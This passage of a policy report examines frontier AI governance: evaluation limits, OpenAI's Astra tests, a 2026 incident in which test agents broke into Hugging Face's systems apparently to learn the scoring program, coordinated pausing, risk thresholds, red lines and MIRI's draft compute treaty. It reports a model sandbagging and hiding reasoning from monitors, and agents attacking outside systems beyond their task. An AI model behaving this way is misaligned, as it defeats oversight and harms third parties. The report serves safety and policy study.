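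The institute also found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. A model can therefore score below a capability threshold because the testers stopped too early, while an attacker with more money could keep going. OpenAI tries to reduce this problem by testing versions of its models that rarely refuse requests, with the best tools available. It still treats any single set of results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

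A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This is more plausible if the model can recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform without them noticing. Astra was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. These tests measured what Astra can do under instruction, so they do not show that it has concealed its abilities on its own initiative.

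Even so, they weaken any rule that relies on testers failing to find a capability. If a model conceals a capability that would trigger safeguards, the developer never has to apply them. OpenAI's framework recommends a cautious upper estimate of a model's capability when the model sandbags, but the company can do this only if it notices the sandbagging.

### Hugging Face and the danger of internal testing

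In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. OpenAI learned of the attack a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated.

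OpenAI believes, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. The company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its largest training runs, which it considered most dangerous, and did not monitor every test. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered this danger. OpenAI's framework requires protection against a misbehaving High model in "large-scale internal deployment", but that phrase may not cover a test.

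Testing for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous, because testers reduce a model's refusals, give it powerful tools and set it hard problems to find out what it can do. An agreement that required more of these tests without setting rules for containing the models could make dangerous incidents more likely.

OpenAI has since extended its safeguards to earlier stages of development. It now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. It estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends containing frontier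 models by training them without live internet access.

The incident also showed that what a model can do differs from what it tends to do. OpenAI later built a simulation with tempting targets outside the assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra might be safer than Sol despite being a better hacker, although a model that detected the test would also get a perfect score. Under a capability threshold, Astra counts as the more dangerous model either way. That ranking makes sense for misuse by people, but to assess the risk of accidents like the one in July, a developer also has to test how the model behaves.

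A rule that covered internal work would require outsiders to see much more of a company than a rule about releases would. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organizations, including METR, examine some of its internal models, code and training data, depending on what each assessment requires. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Companies may accept this kind of access under such pressure, but a rival with no recent scandal has less reason to.

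### If one model fails, everyone pauses

Separate thresholds slow down only the company whose model reaches one. Alaga and Schuett's proposal, coordinated pausing, would extend the effect to its competitors in five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
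4. Researchers study the capability and put safeguards in place.
5. Each developer resumes once it meets agreed safety thresholds.

They describe four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, or hire a single auditor to test all their models. A government could also make the tests and pauses compulsory. The authors consider competition law a serious obstacle to agreements among companies.

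Under such a scheme, OpenAI's announcement about Astra on August 7 would have led Anthropic, Google and others to pause related work. OpenAI would not have fallen behind them, so it would have had less reason to hide or explain away a bad result. Instead, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company put itself at a competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards. Anthropic later delayed some of its own training for six weeks, but said the decision was independent of any safety incidents.

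Sharing results would also make dangerous capabilities harder to miss. Suppose five developers each have a model with the same dangerous capability, and each company's test has a 50% chance of finding it. If the tests are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one will find it. But each company would also be affected by the others' false alarms. If the five companies each test four harmless models a year, and each test has a 2% chance of a false alarm, there is about a 33% chance that everyone will have to pause unnecessarily in a given year. In practice the tests would not be fully independent, because developers use similar methods and would tend to make the same mistakes.

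Deciding what counts as related work is harder. Astra's cyber skills came with broader improvements in programming, and OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models, not just hacking training. If other developers had done the same, a test for one dangerous capability would have stopped much of the industry's most advanced training. Companies might accept such a broad pause for two weeks, but they would want to know in advance what evidence would let them resume.

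Developers would also need to define their thresholds in the same way. Anthropic's policy has no separate cyber threshold, so OpenAI could rate a model like Astra Critical without the model crossing an equivalent threshold at Anthropic. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence".

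In December 2026 OpenAI also suggested a common measure of capability, based on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct next token an average probability of one eighth (using the geometric mean) has a perplexity of 8. Developers' figures are hard to compare, partly because they divide text into tokens differently. If two models give a whole passage the same probability but one uses tokens twice as long, that model could have a perplexity of 16 while the other has 4. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that comparing laboratories is difficult and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

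### Promises that depend on rivals

In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger. It dropped this unilateral pledge on February 24, 2026. In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do on its own from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." The company argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace.

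*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should, but rivals and governments can rely on that much less than on a promise to pause.

OpenAI's framework also lets the company lower its requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce it publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the other developer's. This limits how far they can fall, but a single careless company could still lead OpenAI to weaken them substantially.

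Anthropic has made conditional promises in the other direction. It will try to follow its stricter recommendations for the industry when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so too. This fits the stag hunt described earlier, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the others to be restrained too. Companies could build an agreement on such promises without adopting identical policies, but each would need to see enough of its rivals' tests and internal work to know when its own promise applied.

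## Governments' attempts to agree on risk thresholds and red lines

So far each developer has written its own thresholds. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed to develop shared ones. More than two years later, they have announced none. Meanwhile, campaigners have asked governments for a short list of things that AI must never do or be used for, which sounds simpler than setting thresholds.

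### The Seoul pledge

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gives two examples of severe risk. A model might help non-state groups make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The statement does not mention cyberattacks on essential services, which most developers' policies cover.

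The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which risk would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A government could meet this commitment without agreeing to a numerical threshold. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described the plan in stronger terms, as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

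A day earlier, 16 companies had made a firmer promise, announced in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each would publish, before the Paris summit, the point at which it considered a severe risk intolerable. If it could not keep the risk below that point, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The signatories included Zhipu.ai, a developer from China, whose government had not signed the ministers' promise. But each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate".

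At the Paris summit, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, brought AI developers together with aviation and nuclear power specialists to discuss thresholds. The OECD had also surveyed experts and consulted the public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, the organizers' account of the session, reports no agreed threshold and ends with open questions, including how to measure each kind of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. Participants noticed that developers' policies mostly covered the same dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. Governments still had no common view of where to set the thresholds.

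### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

A risk threshold combines a likelihood with a severity, such as one chance in 10,000 a year of an event that kills more than 1,000 people. A single pair is rarely enough, because it allows the same likelihood for an event that kills 2,000 people as for one that kills 20 million. Regulators in other industries usually set several pairs, with lower likelihoods for higher death tolls. They also have to specify the period, the territory and which causes count. For AI, the territory may have to be the whole world, since people use the same models everywhere.

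In a 2024 paper also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain how to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. Governments or companies first decide how much risk they will accept. They then build a risk model by tracing the paths from an AI system's capabilities to harm and estimating the probability of each step. Finally, they look for the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer added safeguards.

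Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments limit the chance of an AI-caused event with more than 1,000 deaths to 10^-4 (one in 10,000) a year. Five groups a year make a serious attempt to release a pathogen. Experts think a new model would raise each group's chance of success by between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points, or 10^-5 to 10^-3.

*added risk per year* ≈ *attempts per year* × *uplift per attempt*

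The added risk is then between 5 × 10^-5 and 5 × 10^-3 a year. The low estimate is half the limit and the high estimate is 50 times it, so whether the model is acceptable depends on which experts' estimate is used.

Dividing the limit by the number of attempts gives a largest permissible uplift of 2 × 10^-5, or 0.002 percentage points, which is too small to measure directly. Even if no group could succeed without the model, testers would have to give it to about 150,000 groups for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

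Testers can do better by dividing an attempt into stages. Suppose there are five, from the initial idea to the release, and a group has a 10% chance of completing each. The whole attempt would then succeed once in 100,000 times. With five attempts a year, a model that doubles the chance of success at one stage adds 5 × 10^-5 to the annual risk, which is below the limit. Doubling it at two stages adds 1.5 × 10^-4, which exceeds the limit. The capability threshold would therefore be doubling the chance of success at two or more stages. A trial with about 200 people in each group would usually detect a rise from 10% to 20% at a single stage.

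This calculation assumes that success at each stage is independent of success at the others. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that most current risk models assume this, rarely with good reason. If the same skilled tenth of groups succeeded at every stage, 10% of attempts would succeed, rather than one in 100,000. The number of attempts could also change. If easier access to expert help raised it from five a year to 50, the AI model that doubles the success rate at only one stage would add about 9.5 × 10^-4 to the annual risk, more than nine times the limit.

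Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. Their main argument for risk thresholds is that they address harm to society directly rather than through a proxy, so they can help keep companies' conduct in line with what society will accept. A common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company was being much stricter about cyberattacks than about pathogens. And a company that had fixed its limit in advance could not decide that a risk was acceptable after seeing the estimate. It could still bias the estimate, though. When experts' figures differ by a factor of 100, for example, it could rely only on the lowest ones. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different stages, which makes it harder for anyone to bias the overall estimate.

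The choice of baseline also matters. If each developer counts only the risk its model adds to what rivals' models already make possible, all of them can stay under the limit while the total risk keeps rising. Koessler and colleagues warn that each developer might then act recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to.

### Why aviation and nuclear power can use such numbers

Under American aviation rules, failures that prevent safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 10^-4 and broadly acceptable below 10^-6. Between the two, British practice is to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

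Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate such figures from the failure rates of parts. If a plane needs only one of two independent systems, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. American regulators published the first large study of this kind for nuclear reactors in 1975. The analysts started with an accident, such as damage to the reactor core, and worked out which combinations of broken parts and human errors could cause it.

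Jackson and colleagues explain why this method is hard to apply to AI. It requires knowing in advance how a system can fail, and a general-purpose model working in open-ended settings can fail in ways nobody has listed. Improving the model can also suddenly change all the probabilities. The harm also depends on what attackers and defenders do, so failures are not roughly random, as they are with a valve. An attacker searches for one request that gets past a filter and then reuses it.

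The data are also poor. Benchmarks show that a capability exists, but not how often someone would use it to cause harm. Records of cyberattacks often omit whether the attackers used AI. Experts can fill some of the gaps, but they need data to calibrate their judgments. Uplift will also become harder to measure as attackers routinely use AI, because fewer attacks will happen without it to serve as a comparison.

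Some participants in the Paris session objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. That is a good reason to start estimating AI risks now, though not to trust the first estimates. Researchers have built models of AI-assisted cyberattacks that estimate changes in the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success at each step and the damage they do. These models produce wide ranges, but a wide range is still enough for a decision if all of it falls on one side of the limit. In the invented example, even the highest estimate would satisfy a limit of 10^-2 a year.

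### The call for red lines

A red line forbids something outright, so in principle nobody has to estimate how likely it is. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. By July 2026, more than 300 prominent people had signed it, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award (computing's highest honor) and OpenAI's chief scientist.

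The organizers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". They leave the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples. Governments might forbid people to use AI to:

- make decisions about launching nuclear weapons
- kill without meaningful human control
- carry out mass surveillance or social scoring
- pose as a human without saying so
- sexually exploit or manipulate children
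- manipulate whole populations with superhuman persuasion

Other examples concern the systems themselves. Governments might prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, systems that help make weapons of mass destruction, systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without human permission, and systems that people cannot shut down.

Each of these lines is fairly narrow, but together they range from child protection to nuclear strategy, far beyond the few catastrophic capabilities in the argument for a narrow scope. Yet they don't cover every danger the Call names, since none of them would prevent mass unemployment. A longer list might attract governments that care more about surveillance or child protection than about rogue AI, but it also gives each government more lines to object to.

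Several of the prohibitions are less absolute than they look, because they apply to killing without *meaningful* human control or to an *uncontrolled* release. An enforcer would have to decide how much control is enough, which is another threshold. Jackson and colleagues observe that developers' thresholds for "meaningful uplift" are hard to enforce consistently for the same reason.

### Whether anyone could check compliance

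Drafters could try to prevent AI-assisted biological weapons by forbidding people to use AI to make them, requiring AI systems to refuse such requests, or forbidding anyone to build a system that can help.

A ban on dangerous uses of AI is the easiest to accept. Biological weapons, for example, are already illegal, and developers would not have to change their models. But inspectors would have to monitor people instead of models, and would often learn of a violation only after the harm. They might never learn of violations inside a military, since no nuclear power is likely to let foreigners examine its launch systems to confirm that a human makes the decisions. Public uses are easier to check, because an inspector can contact a company's customer service and ask whether a machine is answering.

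*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), an article on the OECD's website, proposes that developers prove before release that a system will not cross a behavioral red line, even when a user tries to make it do so. Each line must therefore be defined precisely enough to test. A system copying itself without approval is fairly easy to identify. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, because a system that asks for more computing power may simply be trying to finish its task. The article recommends describing what is clearly acceptable and what is clearly unacceptable, then using specific cases to narrow the grey area between them.

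Even when a red line is well defined, it is difficult to prove that a model won't cross it. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 randomly chosen requests for help with a weapon and it refuses them all. They can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 3 in 10,000 requests of the same kind. If users made a million such requests, up to about 300 could still succeed. Determined attackers might succeed more often, because they would choose their requests carefully rather than at random.

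The OECD article concludes that developers of many current language models "probably" cannot prove compliance and should redesign their systems if they can't. Requiring such proof would greatly widen an apparently narrow rule. If developers strictly had to prove that a model will never help with a biological weapon, most general-purpose models could be kept off the market, including those people use only for homework or accounting.

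With a ban on the capability, inspectors would need only one successful demonstration to prove a violation, whatever the developer intended. A failed test would be weaker evidence of compliance, because tests can understate what a model can do. But *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites an argument by the researcher Righetti that a model that passes a test of dangerous knowledge isn't necessarily dangerous. It may answer biology questions correctly and still be unable to guide a novice through laboratory work.

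The wording of a red line can greatly change its scope. The Global Call lists self-replication among forbidden behaviors, but its example rule would prohibit systems *capable of* replicating without authorization. An AI agent that can rent a server and install software might be able to copy itself if it had access to its own files, so this rule could cover ordinary programming assistants. A rule against unauthorized replication itself would leave those assistants legal, but inspectors would have to predict how millions of copies of them would behave.

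Tests rarely settle whether a model exceeds a limit, so much depends on who has the burden of proof. Righetti assumes that policymakers will need convincing evidence of danger before they intervene. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". In the invented example, where the estimates fall on both sides of the limit, the developer could proceed under Righetti's assumption but would have to stop under Miotti and Wasil's rule.

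### Where the 2026 deadline stands

The campaign's organizers hoped that governments would endorse initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them more clearly at a UN meeting in Geneva in July. They hoped the UN General Assembly or a group of willing countries would then open the way to treaty negotiations by the end of the year. Even complete success would therefore have started treaty talks but not produced a treaty with enforcement.

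In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). He also wanted independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). In late November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked for safeguards within another year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). By early December, governments had announced no general agreement on red lines.

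Negotiations on autonomous weapons, one of the examples, are much older. On November 21, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to work toward an accord by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. Brazil was one of seven countries that had proposed starting them, and its ambassador said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Nearly 100 of the 128 member countries supported a binding treaty, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed one, and any of the three could block it because the members decide by consensus.

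The failure counts against the view that a narrow scope makes an agreement easy to join. Few prohibitions are narrower than this one, but countries that make such weapons would not accept it. The United States and China had agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, probably because neither wanted to let a machine make that decision anyway. Participation depends on how much the important members would have to give up, and even a narrow rule can prohibit what they most want to keep.

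The organizers of the Global Call point out that smaller countries and campaigners produced the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty without the largest military powers. Governments could avoid a veto of an AI treaty in the same way. A treaty without the countries that build the most capable models might still discourage some uses, but it could not directly limit those models.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

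Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to set risk thresholds. But regulators in different countries already tolerate very different risks. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the risk becomes unacceptable at 10^-4 a year under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, and at 10^-9 a year under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, though the two aren't directly comparable because they cover different activities. The low estimate in the invented example would pass the British limit but would be 50,000 times the Swiss one.

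Governments could set a risk threshold by copying a limit from another industry, looking at the risks people already accept in daily life, or weighing costs against benefits. Shipping regulators have tried weighing costs against benefits. They used company revenue to estimate how much benefit society expects from aviation for each death it risks, then applied the same ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure of AI's benefits because it omits much of the value of scientific discoveries. It also doesn't show which countries receive the benefits and which bear the risks.

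Suppose, again with invented figures, that two countries have equal populations and face the same chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. One is home to the developer, gains $200 billion a year from the model and can vaccinate its people quickly. The other gains $1 billion and would suffer ten times as many deaths. If both weigh deaths against economic gains in the same way, the developer's country will accept a probability of a pandemic 2,000 times as high as the other country.

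If the stricter country sets the limit, the developer's country has a strong reason to stay out of the agreement. If the developer's country sets it, people elsewhere bear a risk they did not accept and gain little from. Sharing more of the benefits, as the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did with peaceful technology, could narrow the gap between the two countries. If the developer's country transferred $20 billion a year and enough vaccine to make the death rates equal, it would accept a probability only about nine times as high as the other country would.

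For now, developers make most of these decisions, and their home governments have more influence over them than other governments do. Participants in the Paris session warned that a precise number can hide the value judgments behind it. To choose a limit of 10^-4 a year, for example, governments must decide whose deaths and whose gains to count, even though the limit looks like an engineering standard.

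## A draft treaty that would stop nearly all large-scale training

Governments that can't agree on how much risk to accept could stop developers well short of any likely danger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, published a draft treaty based on this idea in November 2025. Scher and colleagues on MIRI's governance team wrote the treaty. They think superintelligence could plausibly cause human extinction, and they want to postpone it until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades.

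They oppose a narrow scope even though they worry mainly about one danger, superintelligence, because they think no one can tell in advance which training run will produce it.

### What the draft prohibits

The draft sorts training runs by compute. The last column of the table shows how long each amount would take on 16 Nvidia H100s, which are common AI chips, running at half their top speed in a fast, low-precision mode.

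| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | 7 days to 2 years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with some exemptions | More than 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than 73 days |

The draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. Unlike the European and American laws, the draft would forbid training above its limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much compute as the draft would allow, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took 38 times as much.

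In the monitored band, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and an estimate of the compute before starting. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. They would also check that the run used only methods on an approved list. The treaty's technical body could later order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities.

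This is a lot of supervision for fairly small projects. At $2 per chip-hour, and using the time in the table, a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost less than $6,000. Many university laboratories could afford one, and two foreign or national inspectors would have to approve each run.

The separate limit on further training deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of these are free to download. Governments can't realistically stop people from using them, but they could stop anyone from improving them substantially. However, the draft doesn't specify whether several rounds of further training on the same model count together. If they don't, a developer could use 11 rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP to add almost as much compute as the largest run the treaty allows, unless inspectors noticed the pattern and refused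 approval.

### Why the ceiling is so low

The drafters would prefer to limit capabilities directly. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that they chose to limit compute instead because a dangerous model might already be impossible to contain by the time anyone could test it.

Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. Researchers have "scaling laws", formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as its training compute rises. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which OpenAI proposed as a common measure of text prediction. But a forecaster who knows that perplexity will fall from 8 to 7 in a planned model still can't tell whether that model will be able to do AI research. The formulas also assume that training methods and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly.

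Like Häggström, the team argues that a driver in fog who can't tell how far away the cliff is should brake hard. An example with invented numbers shows how greater uncertainty lowers the ceiling. Suppose negotiators' best guess is that superintelligence takes 10^27 FLOP, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. They will accept a 1% chance that the true figure is below their ceiling. If the curve's standard deviation is half a power of ten, they can set the ceiling at about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. If it is one and a quarter powers of ten, the same best guess requires a ceiling of about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 50 times lower.

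The result also depends on how much risk they accept. With the wider uncertainty, accepting a 10% chance would allow a ceiling of 2.5 × 10^25. The argument for a very low ceiling therefore still requires a decision about acceptable risk, which governments have failed to settle.

Companies have already trained models with 10 to 100 times the ceiling's compute, and no catastrophe has followed, so negotiators could arguably set the ceiling at the level of today's largest models. MIRI agrees that those models aren't yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but favors a much lower ceiling for two reasons. The best models may be close to some dangerous capabilities, and better methods will let developers get more capability from each FLOP before a treaty takes effect.

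The team expected that to take one or two years. If efficiency triples every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 can achieve what took 3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a year earlier. Some of the margin has already gone. MIRI calls even its own ceiling a gamble because it can't rule out someone training a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the treaty begins.

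Uncertainty also widens the scope. A high threshold would affect only a few rich companies, but a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many start-ups and research groups. It would cover Evo 2, the DNA model described earlier, unless the technical body exempted it. And because nobody knows which route leads to superintelligence, the drafters try to close every route they can think of, including better training methods, more efficient chips and AI that doesn't use today's neural networks.

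### Why the draft also limits research

A fixed ceiling would not work if researchers kept finding ways to do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see three ways continued research would defeat the treaty.

Steady progress in efficiency is one problem for the draft, which requires governments to monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If efficiency tripled every year, they would have to lower that limit to about 5 chips after one year, 2 after two years, and less than one after three to keep the same assurance. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which the drafters consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

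Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for a given performance by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A similar jump during the treaty might give governments little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need so much less compute than current methods that the ceiling would not restrain it.

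The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training a model across scattered computers and on designing and making more efficient AI chips. A division of the technical body would classify each restricted activity as prohibited or allowed under monitoring. Countries could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal if it didn't advance general abilities.

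Scientists have accepted limits on their own work before. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to do certain experiments with recombinant DNA, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. But those limits were voluntary and covered a few experiments, while the draft treaty covers much of what AI companies do every day.

To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The drafters estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. They concede that a small group working on a new approach with ordinary hardware would be hard to find.

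Developments in 2026 have weakened this part of the plan. The treaty would let people keep running existing models, which the drafters judged in August 2025 couldn't obviously do much to help create superintelligence. A year later, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Officials who interviewed all 5,000 human researchers would learn little about AI agents running in a secret project.

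Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem and warn that if a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train it. Their draft mostly controls training, and they don't know how hard it would be to monitor all use of finished models. If the treaty began today, it would probably have to restrict some uses of existing models to keep its research ban effective.

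### How the ceiling affects verification

Governments would trust such a treaty only if they could detect cheating. The draft gives each country 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and either move it to a declared site or register its location as one. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Owners could keep their chips and use them for permitted work. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onward, which is feasible because one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced AI processors.

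A higher ceiling would be easier to enforce, because anyone who broke it would need more chips. At the speeds assumed in the table, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days would need about 11,700 H100s. The drafters think intelligence agencies can probably find data centers of around 10,000 chips from their size, heat and power supply. A run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time would need about 117 H100s, and finding a cluster that small would depend mostly on sales records, inspections and informers. MIRI accepts that easier monitoring is a reason for higher thresholds, but gives it little weight.

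This advantage of a higher ceiling shrinks as methods improve. After two years of threefold gains, a violator could get the results of a 10^26 run with about 1,300 chips, and the drafters aren't sure that agencies can find clusters of 1,000. Under a narrow agreement that left research alone, governments would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters or accept weaker checks over time. The agreement might still be worthwhile if they needed only a few years.

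The draft's limit is already hard to enforce. In an appendix, the drafters estimate that domestic authorities could register clusters of 10,000 chips or more on the first day and clusters of 100 by day 100, but clusters of 16 only in the second year, which conflicts with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text. They also think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so sales records are incomplete.

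A country could also hide chips in many small clusters. For example, it could split 1,008 chips into 63 clusters of 16, each exactly at the limit. If software let them train one model together at full efficiency, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days. Slow connections currently make this inefficient. The draft forbids linking clusters in this way or researching methods that would make it practical.

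Inspectors have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how one government could check that another's data centers aren't doing a large training run. An operator could keep a log of its chips' work, and inspectors could repeat some of that work on a computer that both sides trust to check the log. If the logged work accounts for nearly all the available chip-hours, too few remain for a forbidden run.

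Another method works because chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. A data center could be divided into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The chips could still produce text efficiently but couldn't easily combine for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think operators could do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see any code.

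Most of the methods they review need years of development, though physical access can often substitute for missing technology. They also warn that distributed training may force inspectors to watch even relatively small data centers. The draft treaty would require switching off chips whose use nobody could verify.

A narrow scope can also make verification harder. An inspector enforcing a compute ceiling has to count operations, but one enforcing Forethought's rule would also have to work out what a model was for and whether it could automate AI research. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit but would have to study each company's secrets much more closely. The draft treaty avoids most of this work above its ceiling, where it bans nearly everything, but inspectors would need similar access to the code and data of every run in the monitored band.

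The draft's decision-making also has a serious weakness, because either the United States or China could apparently block a surprise inspection of its own sites. Any such inspection needs unanimous approval from an Executive Council, which initially consists of only those two countries. To compensate, the draft relies on their intelligence agencies. It also protects people who report violations, including with asylum. By contrast, under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the drafters used as a model, the council can stop a surprise inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it.

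### What the treaty would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities and the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to centralize computing and track researchers.

They reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because whoever controlled an obedient superintelligence, which they estimate could be as few as one to ten people, might gain unrivaled power. This comparison is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but to someone who thinks it is many decades away, the treaty would seem to create new surveillance powers now to prevent a concentration of power that might be a long way off anyway.

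To reduce the lost benefits, the draft lets people keep using models trained before the treaty, including the most capable ones. The technical body could also exempt safety tests, self-driving cars, medical technology and other activities it considered safe, even if they exceeded the ceiling. Either the United States or China could veto an exemption.

These exemptions overlap with what Forethought would allow, since both plans would let a company train a large model for medicine. The plans differ in how they treat unclear cases. Forethought would leave a large training run alone unless it was aimed at a dangerous capability, while the draft treaty would make the run illegal unless the technical body had approved it. The law would also presume that anyone who broke the limits was trying to build superintelligence. A general assistant that was better than today's models at everything except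 AI research might be legal under Forethought's plan but would almost certainly be illegal under the draft.

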